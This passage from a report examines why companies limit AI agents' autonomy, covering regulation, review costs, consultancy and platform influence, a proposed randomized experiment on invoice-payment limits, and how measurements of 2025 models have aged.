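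Regulation can require human involvement no matter how good the agent is. In the clinical cases that Pereira and colleagues studied, doctors had to approve every note because the notes are legal documents. A company subject to safety regulation told Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues that it must know a tool's weaknesses before using it in daily work. It had built several agents that assess risks together, but they remained an experiment because it couldn't document the limits of their behavior.

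The time and money spent on checking agents' work also matter, more than the price of running the agents. Several teams interviewed by Pan and colleagues considered the price of running a model negligible compared with the wages of doctors or senior engineers. Building a set of test cases was expensive, and two teams spent months collecting and labeling data. Two practitioners in the 12-company study found that, for some specialized programming tasks, writing the code themselves was faster than checking an agent's version line by line.

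Interviewees gave these reasons, which may be incomplete. For example, a manager who copied a payment limit from a consultant's slide could sincerely say a year later that they set it because of concerns about reliability.

### Signs of outside advice

Consultancies' vocabulary has spread into research on practice. Pereira and colleagues open their chapters with published findings, many of them from McKinsey and Accenture, and adopt terms such as "high performers" and "Proof of Concept Factory". Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues rate companies on a maturity ladder, although two of the researchers helped develop it from interviews with practitioners. But shared vocabulary is weak evidence that consultancies influenced an organization's decisions. A team that would have required human approval anyway may call that step "human in the loop" because the term is common.

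Hired integrators are a stronger sign of outside influence. The Stanford researchers learned about the logistics company's invoice system from an executive at a technology services company, and several other executives at such companies described clients' projects to them. An integrator in that position probably helped decide which invoices the clerks would still see. According to the case study, the president accepted 80% accuracy, but there is no record of who first proposed it.

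Companies that deploy AI can also influence consultancies. In another case in the study, a technology services company built an invoice system for its own use and then sold versions to clients. According to an executive at the company, one of the world's three largest consulting companies now uses the system.

There are also signs that packaged platforms influence deployment. The level 3 company used tools that came with its cloud platform. Claude Code requires approval of each action by default, and most sessions keep at least some manual approval, even among experienced users. This could be because users follow the default or because they want to approve actions.

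Some evidence counts against outside influence. Of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed, 17 wrote their own agent software instead of using an outside framework, wanting more flexibility, simplicity or security. But these were mostly teams at technology companies and startups, which need advisers least. The pump manufacturer is more like the logistics company. Accenture, IBM and SAP were among the study's donors, though its findings do little to promote autonomy.

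### Why influence is hard to prove

None of these researchers report asking who had proposed an agent's limits. Even if they had asked, comparing companies with and without advisers could mislead. Suppose 60% of companies that hire a consultancy let agents pay invoices on their own, and 30% of companies that don't hire one do the same. Consultancies would appear to have doubled the share.

Now suppose the advice had no effect at all. Some companies were enthusiastic about agents from the start, and 70% of these let an agent pay alone, whoever advises them. Among the other companies, 20% do. If enthusiasts make up 80% of the consultancy's clients but only 20% of the companies without one, the shares are:

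With a consultancy: 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 20% = 60%

Without one: 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 20% = 30%

The entire difference comes from which companies hired the consultancy. A researcher could adjust for company size or industry, but a company's enthusiasm is rarely recorded. The bias can also go in the opposite direction if nervous companies hire advisers to help set up controls.

Timing doesn't settle whether consultancies' advice changes what companies do either. If a consultancy recommends a €5,000 limit in March and many clients have one by June, the advice may have caused the change. The March report may also describe limits that companies were already testing, since consultants write about what they see at clients and Gartner chooses topics based on clients' searches. Or a better model released in February could have led the consultants and the companies to the same conclusion separately.

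### A study that could settle it

An experiment could remove the difference between companies that seek advice and those that don't. Researchers could recruit 180 mid-sized companies that are about to install the same invoice agent. Each company would first write down the payment limit it plans to use. The researchers would then randomly choose half the companies to receive a consultancy's advice, including its autonomy scale, and give the others only the technical manual.

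The same experiment could also test default settings. A second random draw would give half the companies software that requires approval for every payment and the other half software that pays invoices of up to €500 without approval. Every company would know its setting and could change it.

The researchers would use the agents' logs for a year to track each company's limit and how many payments were made without approval. They would also count wrong payments, late fees and hours of review. This would show separately whether companies read the advice, whether it changed their limits, and whether the change saved or cost them money.

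With 90 companies in each group, the study would have about an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 30% to 50% in the share that let the agent make payments on its own. Detecting an increase from 30% to 40% would take about 350 companies per group. That is a large study for a university, but a software vendor with thousands of customers could run the part about defaults fairly cheaply.

The experiment would still measure only the effect of additional advice, because finance chiefs in the group without advice would already have read years of articles about agents. Companies may also give less weight to free advice than to advice they have paid for.

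Researchers could study paid advice by linking agents' logs to payment records like those in the Belgian study by Bijnens and colleagues. They would compare how a company's limits on its agents changed after it hired a consultancy with changes at companies whose limits had previously followed the same trend. This would be weaker evidence than an experiment because a new finance chief might both hire the consultancy and raise the limit. It would still be much better than asking executives whether advice influenced them.

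### How far the measurements have aged

Most of the detailed measurements describe agents that ran on 2025 models. Ten of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed named Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1 or OpenAI's o3. Newly published surveys can also rely on old data. Dynatrace (2026) released another study in August, which found that teams prioritized human oversight over more automation, but it had collected the responses between October 2025 and January 2026.

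Caution made sense with those models. Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities*, tested models as customer support agents at a simulated online retailer in November and December 2025. The best model, GPT-5.2, failed about 40% of 150 tasks. Several weaker models searched for graphics cards from "Vortex Labs", found nothing because the name was stored as "VortexLabs", and reported that the shop didn't carry them. An invoice agent could fail to find a supplier for the same reason. Ritchie and colleagues concluded that the ten-step limits reflected what the models could actually do.

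Agents have improved a lot since then. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often agents complete paid freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent initially scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

A small improvement in per-step accuracy can justify a much longer run. In the earlier example, an agent that got 98% of steps right completed about 82% of ten-step jobs. At 99.8%, it would complete about the same share of hundred-step jobs (0.998¹⁰⁰). A team that limited its agent to ten steps in 2025 because of errors may now be able to allow far more steps at the same risk, if it has measured the improvement on its own work.

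Anthropic argued in February 2026 that models could already handle more autonomy than users gave them. The longest Claude Code runs had grown from under 25 minutes to over 45 in about three months. They grew steadily instead of jumping with each new model, which suggests that users' habits and the product mattered as well as the model's ability. Anthropic earns more when customers use its agents more, but it also published evidence that complicates this account, including a slight decline in the longest runs after mid-January.

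Some reasons for caution remain even as models improve. The law may still require a doctor's signature, and a company may still keep confidential data away from the best models. Review can become a tighter bottleneck, since a more productive agent gives the same reviewers more to read. Improvements also don't reach every system at once. One team that Pan and colleagues interviewed kept older models running because newer ones broke its agent's workflow.

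The pump manufacturer should therefore sort its limits by why it set them. If it set the automatic payment limit at zero in October 2025 because the agent misread one invoice in ten, it should repeat the test with a current model. If it has a clerk phone suppliers to confirm new bank details because an email can be forged, it should not drop that check just because a better model is available.
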